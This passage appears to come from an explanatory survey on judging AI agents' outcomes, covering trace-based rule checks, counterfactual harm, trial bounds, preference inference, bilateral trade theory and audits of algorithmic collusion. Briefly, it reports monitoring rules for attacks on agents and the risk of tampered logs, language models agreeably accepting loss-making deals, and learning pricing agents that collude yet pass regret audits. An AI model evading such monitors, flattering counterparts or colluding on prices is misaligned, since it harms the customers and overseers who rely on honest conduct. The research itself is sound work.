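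Labelling caused errors too. The software classified tools by words in their names, and its labels exactly matched the researchers' own for 47 of 54 names. An early list of approval words included "ack", which also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. The software also labelled some tools that only read data as approvals or payments. Correcting these mistakes raised the detection rate from 62 to 70 per cent and lowered the false alarm rate from 32 to 29 per cent.

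A more specific rule made better use of the traces by raising an alarm only if the agent sent money to someone who had not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with the general rule about payments, it reduced false alarms in the banking tasks from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs, but it also reduced detection from 79 to 70 per cent. It would flag only the first payment to the crate supplier, rather than every payment as the general rule would, provided that later traces included the account history.

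How useful an alarm is also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1 per cent of an operator's runs are successful attacks and the rest are harmless, and that the five general rules perform as they did in the study. Out of 10,000 runs, the operator could expect:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 2,898 | 7,002 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 2,968 | 7,032 | 10,000 |

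Only 70 of the 2,968 alarms would be true, or about 2 per cent. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 29 per cent to 0.7 per cent for half of the alarms to be true at the same detection rate. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suitable for selecting runs for people to review but not for blocking actions automatically. An operator using them this way would still have to review 30 per cent of all runs and would miss 30 of the 100 attacks.

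All of these checks assume an honest record, but an attacker may be able to tamper with the record itself.

### Which premises hold up

The replay study weakens the premise that everything a rule refers to is recorded. Better logging would add the missing timestamps, but not approvals that nobody had a chance to give. The premise that rules are precise also looks weaker for language-model agents. There is no agreed threshold for "warmly", people disagreed about ordinary household norms, and refusals passed even the exact rule about names in tool output.

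The premise that a rule check concerns only what happened still holds. Kekatos and colleagues decided whether an agent had paid someone not listed in the account data without estimating what it would otherwise have done with the money. Where the labels were correct, the verdict followed from the trace and the rule alone. Operators can therefore make such checks more reliable by recording more events, letting users confirm risky actions and testing their labellers.

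## Compared with what is an agent made better or worse off?

As the rival's offer of 90 showed, the choice of baseline can determine whether the crate deal counts as a gain for the customer. Suppose again that the crates are worth 130 to the customer, so that the deal gives the customer a utility of 30 and the supplier 40. There are at least four possible baselines:

- No agreement. The customer keeps its money and the supplier makes no crates.
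- The previous state of affairs. Last month, say, the same supplier charged the customer 85 for ten crates.
- A default policy, meaning what the parties do unless someone decides otherwise. Here it is a standing order for eight crates at 10 each, where each crate is worth 13 to the customer and costs the supplier 6.
- The best available alternative. The rival would have sold the customer ten crates for 90.

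| Baseline | Customer's utility in the baseline | Customer's gain from the deal | Supplier's utility in the baseline | Supplier's gain from the deal | Pareto improvement for the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | +30 | 0 | +40 | Yes |
| Last month's price | 45 | −15 | 25 | +15 | No |
| Standing order | 24 | +6 | 32 | +8 | Yes |
| Rival's offer | 40 | −10 | 0 | +40 | No |

If the talks had failed, the customer might have gone to the rival, in which case "no agreement" and "best available alternative" would be the same baseline. The supplier may also have had a better alternative. If another buyer would have paid 110, the supplier gave up 10 by selling to this customer, and both parties would have done better elsewhere.

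### Who chooses the baseline?

An evaluator can use evidence to establish whether the rival had ten crates in stock and what it would have charged, but not whether the rival's offer is the right comparison. Suppose the supplier had bought up the rival's stock before the talks, so that the customer could only accept the deal or go without. The deal would then leave the customer better off than no agreement, but worse off than buying from the rival before its stock was gone. To choose between these baselines, an evaluator has to make a normative judgement about whether the supplier was entitled to buy the stock.

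In a similar case from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. She has failed to benefit him but hasn't harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, she has harmed him by keeping them. The default action differs because her obligations differ. The paper offers no general method for choosing the default, but compares it to a medical researcher's choice between testing a drug against a placebo and testing it against another drug.

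A contract can supply a default, since a customer who has paid is entitled to delivery. But if the default is whatever the contract requires, a supplier that keeps the contract can't count as harming the customer, because its action is the default. The welfare evaluation then adds nothing to the rule check, and it can't detect that the customer lost 20 by signing a contract for crates worth only 80.

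The baseline also affects behaviour if designers build it into an agent's objective. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) studies agents that lose reward for changing their surroundings compared with a baseline, such as doing nothing. A poor baseline can give an agent bad incentives, for example to interfere with events it didn't cause. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent driving a car, because the car may crash if nobody steers it, and the agent would then go unpenalised for causing the same damage. Following the road would be a better baseline, but an equivalent is hard to define for every task.

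### Harm compared with a default action

Once someone has chosen a default action, Richens and colleagues measure harm by how much better off the person would have been under it. For outcomes that can be listed, their formula is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y\*. The agent took action a in circumstances x, and outcome y followed. The default action is ā, and the probability is the chance that it would have led to y\*, given everything that did happen. U is the utility of the person affected. The maximum leaves out cases in which the default would have been no better. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

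Suppose the customer's agent would by default have approached the rival, which had a 50 per cent chance of having crates at 90. If the rival had none, the customer would have gone without crates. The expected harm of the actual deal is 0.5 × (40 − 30) = 5, and the expected benefit is 0.5 × (30 − 0) = 15. Benefit minus harm is 10, which is the customer's expected gain over the default. Richens and colleagues proved that the two are always equal.

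Their main example shows why the same gain can involve different amounts of harm. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. There are two treatments, and the default is to give neither:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Cures 60%, does nothing for 40% | Cures 80%, kills 20% |
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who recover only because of the treatment | 30% | 40% |
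| Patients who die only because of the treatment | 0% | 10% |

With treatment 1, half of the 40 per cent whom it doesn't affect recover anyway, so 80 per cent recover in total. With treatment 2, half of the 20 per cent whom it kills would otherwise have lived, so its expected harm is 0.1 if survival counts as 1 and death as 0. An evaluator can't distinguish the treatments by their recovery rates alone and also needs a causal model of how each one works.

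Richens and colleagues propose that agents maximise utility minus λh, where h is the harm the agent causes and λ sets how strongly it should avoid causing harm. They tested this on a model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Compared with the dose with the greatest average effect, a slightly lower dose reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the average effect by only 2 per cent.

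### When something else would have caused the same loss

A simple comparison with the default can miss harm when a second cause would have had the same effect. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a philosopher's example in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. Yet most people would say that the heart attack harmed him.

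Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being below which harm is possible. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The person's actual utility is below the default utility.
- The event, rather than some alternative event, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation lets us hold some actual facts fixed while changing the event. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. So the heart attack caused his death, and it harmed him if the default utility is that of being alive. The test gives a similar answer if a supplier cancels a delivery just before a flood that would have stopped the van. If we hold fixed that the flood stopped no van and remove the cancellation, the crates arrive.

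Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdicts with a more general version of their formula, which counts only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. In their example, Alice robs Bob, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice hadn't. To find the direct harm, the evaluator ignores the effect of Alice's robbery on Eve's behaviour. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the evaluator too much freedom, since there is no principle for deciding which routes to count.

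They also describe a doctor who follows the guidelines in prescribing a medicine, to which the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives a harm of zero, although the medicine clearly hurt the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that someone who asks about the medicine's effects should compare it with no treatment.

They in turn argue that the causal definition implies harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter shoots the soldier because nobody is rescuing him, and another would have shot him if the officer had tried, so the officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so by the causal definition the officer harmed the soldier.

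Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default utility. In their example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in European countries where they don't. To apply either their definition or the formula, the evaluator has to make the normative decision and needs a causal model, which a trace of one run doesn't supply.

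### What a randomised trial can and can't establish

Evaluators often have data on many individuals but no reliable causal model. Each individual receives only one treatment, so evaluators never observe how the same person would have fared under the other. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) studies what such data can establish about the "fraction negatively affected", the share of individuals who would have a good outcome under the old treatment but a bad one under the new.

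Suppose a marketplace gives a new purchasing agent to a random half of its customers, and an outcome is good if the customer gains from its order. Good outcomes occur for 50 per cent of customers with the old agent and 70 per cent with the new one. Both columns below fit these results:

| How 100 customers would fare | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome with either agent | 50 | 20 |
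| Good outcome only with the new agent | 20 | 50 |
| Good outcome only with the old agent | 0 | 30 |
| Bad outcome with either agent | 30 | 0 |

So between 0 and 30 per cent of customers may have been harmed by the switch. If p₀ and p₁ are the rates of good outcomes with the old and new agents, the bounds are

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

A larger trial would measure the two rates more precisely, but even unlimited data would leave the range at 0 to 30 per cent.

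If the marketplace also records characteristics of its customers, it can calculate these bounds within each group of similar customers and average them. Kallus proved that the averaged bounds are sharp, meaning that no method can narrow them without further information or assumptions. For a switch that affects everyone, the data determine the exact fraction only if, in almost every group, at least one of the two treatments produces the same outcome for every customer, which seldom happens.

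The trial does identify the average gain of 20 percentage points, because this depends only on the two rates. It doesn't show whether the switch was a Pareto improvement for the customers, which would require that none of them lost. A trial can rule out a Pareto improvement if good outcomes become less common in some group. It can confirm that nobody moved from a good outcome to a bad one only if, in every group, either nobody did well before or everybody does well now. Even then, a customer could have lost, because one whose gain falls from 40 to 30 still has a good outcome.

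So far, each customer has had a fixed outcome with each agent. If outcomes also depend on luck, "harmed" has a weaker meaning. Suppose every customer has a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome with the old agent and a 70 per cent chance with the new one, and the two outcomes are independent. Each customer then has a 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent, chance of doing well with the old agent and badly with the new one, even though the new agent improves everyone's chances. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) points out that, in models of this kind, even patients whose chances of recovery rise with treatment have a positive probability of harm.

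### Narrowing the range

Suppose half of the customers are small firms and half are large ones. The table gives two possible sets of results, both with the same overall rise from 50 to 70 per cent:

| Small firms, old → new | Large firms, old → new | Share of all customers harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | Not recorded | 0–30% |
| 10% → 50% | 90% → 90% | 0–10% |
| 20% → 80% | 80% → 60% | 10–30% |

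In the last row, the switch can't have been a Pareto improvement, because at least 20 per cent of the large firms lost a good outcome.

More characteristics can narrow the range further, but they also make the groups smaller and the rates within them harder to estimate. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, proved that dividing people into at most four groups is enough to reach the sharp bounds. The groups are defined by whether a person's chance of a good outcome is higher with the new treatment, and whether the chances with the two treatments add up to more than one. Researchers must estimate these chances, and poor estimates make the range wider than necessary. But the bounds remain valid apart from sampling error, because their validity depends only on the random assignment of treatments. Some earlier methods obtained an exact figure by making assumptions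 that no trial can test, for example that a person's two possible outcomes are independent once the recorded characteristics are known.

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, calculate separate bounds for direct harm and for harm through an intermediate effect. In an example adapted from theirs, a new purchasing agent changes the price directly and also changes how soon the crates arrive. Half of the customers would lose from the price change but recover the loss through the change in delivery, and the other half would lose from the change in delivery but recover the loss through the price. Nobody loses overall, but each change alone would harm half of the customers. An evaluator who knew only the overall effect would not learn that reversing one of the changes could leave some customers worse off. Even a randomised trial gives only bounds on the two kinds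 of harm, and Yan and colleagues use recorded characteristics to narrow those bounds.

Assumptions about behaviour can also help. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that requires an expert to choose from a shortlist of possible answers. The software causes harm if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 80 of 100 diagnoses right. Suppose also that the shortlists would omit the correct answer in 5 of those 80 cases and include it in 15 of the 20 that the doctor got wrong.

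If shortening a list never makes an expert miss a correct answer that is still on it, the software harms exactly 5 of the 100 decisions. Nobody can verify this assumption, because an expert can't make the same decision twice under identical conditions. An experiment can test a weaker assumption, that experts are on average at least as likely to find the correct answer on a shorter list that includes it. Under that assumption, the software harms between 5 and 20 decisions. Using predictions from two studies with human participants, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between average accuracy and harm.

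### Should individual harm guide decisions?

Some statisticians think decision-makers should consider only how outcomes are distributed under each option, not who would have fared better under another. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) warn in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* that if the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the policy the counterfactual approach recommends.

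An example from Gelman and Mikhaeil shows how this can happen. A player must choose between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1 in 6 chance of death and the other with a 1 in 7 chance. Suppose the outcomes are independent, and a utility function gives 1 for being saved by choosing the first game and 0.5 for being saved by choosing the second. The player would survive only in the first game with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and only in the second with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. The expected utility is 5/42 for the first game and 3/42 for the second, so maximizing expected utility means choosing the more dangerous game.

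Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the roulette example shows only that this utility function is wrong for roulette, and that the same function can be reasonable elsewhere. They imagine a judge who can release an arrested person or demand cash bail. If released, 5/6 of such people would avoid rearrest before trial, compared with 6/7 under bail. Under the same independence assumption, bail would prevent a rearrest for 14 per cent of people and cause one for 12 per cent. A judge might give more weight to the harm caused by state coercion than to the rearrests it prevents.

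Mueller and Pearl, who defend the counterfactual approach, give the example of a hypothetical drug that reduces deaths among men by 28 percentage points in a trial. By adding data on men who chose for themselves whether to take it, they show that the drug would kill 21 per cent of men, all of whom would have lived without it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that average effects reveal the same danger if analysts use the same data. Among men who wouldn't have chosen the drug, it raises deaths by 70 percentage points. They prove that, under Mueller and Pearl's assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether the data show harm. The firms in the last row of the table above are an example, since the lower bound is positive only because the average fell among large firms.

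Agreement about when data prove harm doesn't settle how to rank treatments. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give a hypothetical example with three options for patients with latent tuberculosis (TB), whose outcomes they rank from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Option | Outcomes, with ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent TB (4) | 3.5 |
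| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant TB (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant TB (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

At least half of the patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A hospital that switches whenever at least as many patients benefit as lose would therefore end up using weak antibiotics. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

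The cycle depends on the hospital changing its baseline after each switch. If it compared both drugs with no treatment, strong antibiotics would harm at most half of the patients and weak ones at least two-thirds, so strong ones would rank as less harmful. Koch and colleagues accept that rankings can be inconsistent when they depend on the available options. They also prove that counterfactual preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if people state them over all the potential outcomes together, instead of only the outcome that occurs.

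Consistent preferences can still require information that nobody has. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025), Koch and Imai proved that, under standard assumptions, data identify the expected loss from a decision only if the loss is additive, meaning a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. A special penalty for turning a good outcome into a bad one isn't additive, because it depends on both outcomes. A marketplace that wants to maximise the average number of good outcomes can therefore act on the trial's two rates, but one that wants to avoid harming individual customers has to decide what to do when the share of customers harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent.

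### When one agent's treatment changes another's outcome

These analyses of trial data also assume that one individual's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls such treatment "individualistic", and Kallus makes the same assumption. The assumption is plausible for many drugs but often false for agents that compete or negotiate with one another.

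Suppose 200 customers each want ten crates, but the supplier can fill only 100 orders. With the old purchasing agents, half of the customers succeed. In a trial, 100 customers get a new agent that responds faster, and all of them receive their crates, which leaves none for the other 100. Kallus's bounds are both zero, so an evaluator who overlooked the competition would conclude that the new agent harms nobody. But about 50 of the customers without it would have received crates if nobody had used it. If everyone gets the new agent, half will succeed, as before, and the apparent gain of 100 percentage points will disappear.

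Without interference, meaning that a customer's outcome doesn't depend on which agents other customers use, each customer has two potential outcomes, one for each agent. With interference, the outcome can depend on every customer's agent, so with ten customers and two agents, each customer has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 potential outcomes. If customers in different towns don't compete, a marketplace could assign whole towns to the old or new agent at random. This would identify the average effect of giving everyone in a town the new agent, but it wouldn't show which customers gained or lost.

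The baseline must also specify what the other agents do. Suppose each successful order is worth 30 to the customer after paying for the crates, and the new agent costs 5. If all 200 customers use it, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 30 − 5 = 10. A single customer who went back to the old agent would get no crates and a utility of 0, so compared with this baseline each customer gains 10. If nobody used the new agent, each customer would have an expected utility of 15, so compared with that baseline each loses 5.

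## Can hidden preferences be learned well enough to judge an outcome?

Every gain calculated so far has depended on a known utility, such as the 130 that ten crates are worth to the customer. An evaluator of real agents has to learn these utilities from what the parties do or say. The same behavior may fit several different preferences, and the parties may lie if they benefit from it. Even honest parties may have to disclose an impractical amount of information before anyone can confirm that an outcome is efficient.

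### What a choice reveals

Economists often infer preferences from choices, but the customer's signing at a price of 100 shows that it values the crates at 100 or more only if the customer chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine this kind of inference when nobody knows how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour.

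At least three descriptions fit a customer who signs at 100:

| How the customer decides | Its gain if it signs | Its gain if it refuses | Implied value of the crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the larger gain | +30 | 0 | 130 |
| Takes the option with the smaller gain | −30 | 0 | 70 |
| Signs whatever it is offered | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The customer in the top row maximises a reward, and the middle customer minimises the negative of the same reward. Few people behave like the middle customer, but a language model might well behave like the bottom one. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) report that leading models accept deals that leave them with negative utility. The researchers attribute this partly to training that rewards agreeableness.

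Observing more of the customer's behaviour isn't enough by itself to reveal their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a way of turning a reward function into behaviour) would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. So even an observer who knew what the customer would do in every situation couldn't rule out any reward function from that knowledge alone.

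Choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't reliably identify what the customer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions in any reasonable programming language, so a customer who wants the crates and chooses well is about as simple as one who doesn't want them and chooses badly. They also argue, without a full proof, that a realistic account of a person is more complicated than either the bottom row or a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, because a realistic planner would have to include many details of how people choose. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

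We can again infer preferences if we add assumptions that don't come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. For example, if we assume that the customer always chooses what is best for it, and we see it buy the crates at 120 but refuse them at 140, we can infer that they are worth between 120 and 140 to it.

A weaker assumption is noisy rationality, under which better options are more likely but not certain. The probability of buying at price p is then

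1 / (1 + e^(−β(v − p)))

where v is the value of the crates and β measures how reliably the customer picks the better option. Suppose it buys in 73 per cent of the weeks when the price is 100. The crates are worth 110 if β is 0.1 and 120 if β is 0.05, so one price isn't enough to determine the value. If the customer also buys in 27 per cent of the weeks when the price is 120, then β must be 0.1 and the value 110.

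This estimate depends on the assumption that mistakes are random. A customer who reorders a product out of habit makes the same mistake every week, and the formula would overestimate how much they value the product. Some researchers have instead modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimated them together with the preferences.

It also helps to assume that the customer would rather keep its money. If it always took the worse option, it would then buy only when the price exceeded the value of the crates. It couldn't buy at 120 and refuse at 140, so these two choices rule out the middle row of the table, while the single choice at 100 doesn't.

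### What honest answers cost

An evaluator could ask the parties for their valuations, but if the answers affect the price or a refund, the customer has a reason to understate how much it values the crates and the supplier to overstate its costs.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no trading procedure can fully overcome this problem. Their theorem concerns a seller with one indivisible object and a single buyer. Each party's valuation is a private type, meaning that the other party can't observe it. The valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range. The two ranges overlap, so that nobody knows in advance whether a trade would be worthwhile. Utility is measured in money. Under these conditions, no procedure has all of the following properties:

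- Efficiency: the parties trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and only then.
- Incentive compatibility: each party does best by reporting its valuation truthfully if the other does.
- Individual rationality: neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Budget balance: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the parties traded whenever v exceeded c, the average gain would be 1/6. But to make honesty worthwhile, the procedure has to let each party keep as much as it could get by lying. A buyer with value v would trade with probability v, and the gain needed to keep it honest is the integral of that probability from 0 to v, or v²/2, which averages 1/6. The seller also needs 1/6 on average, so together they need 1/3. This is twice what the trade creates,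 so an outsider would have to pay the difference.

One way to close the gap is to give up the least valuable trades. If the parties trade only when v exceeds c by at least k, then

average gain from trade = 1/6 − k²/2 + k³/3

average gain needed for honesty = (1 − k)³/3

The two are equal, at 9/64, when k is 1/4. No procedure with the other three properties can do better. Although 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades don't take place, these are the ones with small gains, so the procedure still secures 84 per cent of the possible gain.

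Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson can achieve the maximum. The buyer and the seller submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. To apply this to the crates, treat all ten as one object and suppose that value and cost can each be anything from 0 to 200. In equilibrium, the customer offers two-thirds of its value plus about 17, and the supplier asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 50:

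| Value to customer | Cost to supplier | Customer offers | Supplier asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 60 | 103 | 90 | They trade at about 97 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | 90 | No trade |

In the bottom row, both parties would have gained at any price between 60 and 80. Neither party's offer equals its true valuation, but an evaluator who was sure that the customer followed this strategy could infer the customer's valuation of 130 from its offer of 103. This inference again requires an assumption about the planner.

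An outsider willing to pay can get honest reports without losing any trades. Suppose the customer pays the cost the supplier reports, and the supplier receives the value the customer reports. Each party's report then affects only whether they trade, so neither can gain by lying. With a value of 130 and a cost of 60, the customer pays 60, the supplier receives 130 and the outsider contributes 70.

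The theorem doesn't apply to every negotiation. If everyone knows that the crates are worth at least 110 to the customer and cost the supplier at most 90, a fixed price of 100 works without any reports. The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is always worth the same to a party. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that without this assumption, efficient trade is possible if the parties are risk-averse enough or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough. Real contracts usually cover more than a single object and its price. Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that economists have done little work on negotiations over several issues in which money also changes hands.

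If an evaluator surveys the parties after the trade and nothing depends on their answers, the parties have no financial reason to lie or to answer carefully.

### Proving that an outcome is efficient

Even honest parties may have to communicate a lot to show that an outcome is the best one. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, studied how much parties must communicate to find an allocation of goods with the highest total value. They proved that any procedure that finds one must also reveal supporting prices, at which each party prefers its own share to any other share it could buy.

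Suppose one crate of fruit and one of ice are available. Customer A wants both or neither and values the pair at 60, while customer B values either crate, or both, at 40. Giving both crates to A creates a value of 60, and no other allocation creates more than 40. Setting a single price for each crate can't prove that this allocation is best. B will want a crate unless each costs at least 40, but then the pair costs at least 80 and A won't buy it.

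Prices for bundles can prove it:

| | Fruit only | Ice only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to A | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Price to B | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A confirms that it does best by buying both crates, for a gain of 20, and B confirms that it can't gain anything. Any way of dividing the two crates between A and B brings in exactly 40 at these prices, so no allocation can have a total value above 20 + 0 + 40 = 60. Each customer only had to compare the options on its own price list, without disclosing its valuations. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) shows that, for a large class of standards, the way to verify an outcome that reveals the least information is to have each party check that the outcome is the best one within a set of options assigned to it.

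The lists soon become too long to use. With L different items and two parties, Nisan and Segal found that the parties need a price for each of the 2ᴸ − 1 bundles. That is 1,023 prices for ten different crates and more than a billion for 30. If the ten crates are identical, ten prices are enough because only the quantity matters. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't necessarily make the problem much easier. In general, the parties need exponentially many messages to guarantee a larger share of the possible gain than they would get by auctioning everything as a single bundle.

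The log of an ordinary purchase records the price of one bundle, which is very little of what an auditor would need to certify that the goods went to the right people.

Even an auditor who knew every valuation could find it hard to rule out a Pareto improvement. Suppose one party owns a large crate that it values at 100 and a second party values at 100.50. The second party owns many small crates, and the two parties agree on the value of each one, which is always a whole number. If they can only swap crates, the one exchange that helps either party without hurting the other is the large crate for small crates worth exactly 100 in total. To find out whether that exchange is possible, the auditor has to solve the subset-sum problem, which means determining whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. No known method does this quickly in every case.

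The welfare sum is easy to check in the same example if the utilities are on a common scale. The large crate should go to the party that values it at 100.50, and it makes no difference who gets the small ones. If the parties can pay each other, the Pareto check becomes easy too, because the second party can buy the large crate for between 100 and 100.50.

### Auditing prices when costs are unknown

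A regulator may be able to answer a narrower question, whether a seller is colluding, without learning everyone's preferences. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose auditing pricing software that might keep prices above the competitive level. They count a seller as non-colluding if it charges roughly the most profitable price given what its rivals and customers are doing. The seller's regret measures how far its profit falls short of what that price would earn.

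Suppose a supplier charges 120 and half of its potential customers buy. At a price of 100, 80 per cent of them would have bought. Whether the supplier should regret its choice depends on its cost:

| Assumed cost | Profit per potential customer at 120 | Profit per potential customer at 100 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| 70 | 25 | 24 | 0 |

The audit uses calibrated regret, which treats each price separately. For all the rounds in which the seller charged 120, the auditor looks for the alternative price that would have earned the most in those rounds, and then does the same for every other price. If pₜ is the price in round t, xₜ(p) is the share of customers who would have bought at price p, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, the regret over T rounds at cost c is

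R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)]

A simpler measure compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which this measure misses a more profitable pricing rule. Valuations lie between 0 and 1, and one seller can recognise customers who value both sellers' goods at no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the seller has no regret by the simpler measure. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

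The auditor needs to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. It can estimate this if the software chooses prices partly at random and logs the probability of each price, the price charged and the resulting sales. Suppose the seller had a 10 per cent chance of charging 100 in a given week. If it charged 100 and made a sale, the auditor counts ten sales at 100, and if it charged another price, the auditor counts none. These estimates are far off in any single week but correct on average. The random prices work like the randomised trials described earlier. A seller that doesn't vary its prices can add a little random variation.

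Finally, the auditor calculates the regret for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest figure. The seller passes if this figure, plus a margin for sampling error, is below a threshold.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) extends the audit to sellers that never charge certain prices. If a seller has charged 100 but never 110, the auditor assumes that as many customers would have bought at 110 as at 100. This is the highest number possible, since demand doesn't rise with price. The seller then has to prove that its regret is low.

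The method can need a very large amount of data. With ten possible prices between 0 and 1, a 1 per cent minimum chance of charging each, a target regret of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, its formula gives about 170 billion rounds. That is enough even in the worst case and may be far more than necessary, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the method is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

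Passing the audit shows only that the seller's prices would be competitive at some plausible cost. Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 that used Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, for a million rounds. In most of the 100 runs, the sellers ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium. The lower-cost seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the threshold were 0.006 and the regulator considered a cost of 0.3 plausible, the seller would pass. The regulator would have to investigate the seller's actual costs to rule out 0.3.

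The audit also covers only a single run of the software, so a seller that tosses a coin to decide whether to use a collusive program passes if it happens to use the competitive one. Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion, because a seller that is bad at setting prices has high regret too. The audit also doesn't measure what customers gain. A monopolist could pass by charging the monopoly price, since that is the most profitable response to its customers' demand.

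*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends that regulators require low calibrated regret, partly because they can test for it without inspecting a company's source code. This requirement may conflict with recent laws in New York and California that aim to stop pricing algorithms from exchanging information. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that for a broad class of learning algorithms, there are markets in which sellers can't achieve low calibrated regret without generating information that is valuable to them. A seller in such a market might be unable to comply with both rules.

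### Estimating preferences from conversation

Agents that negotiate in ordinary language also reveal something about their preferences in what they say. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) combines what agents say with the offers they make. The method starts with a list of hypotheses about how much each issue matters to an agent. A language model extracts statements such as "this issue is important" from the conversation, and the method updates the probability of each hypothesis.

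For example, an evaluator might think the customer is equally likely to give delivery 40 per cent or 70 per cent of the total weight. The method assumes that the more an agent cares about an issue, the more likely it is to mention it. If the customer says that delivery is important, the probability that its weight is 70 per cent rises from 50 per cent to 0.7/(0.4 + 0.7), or 64 per cent.

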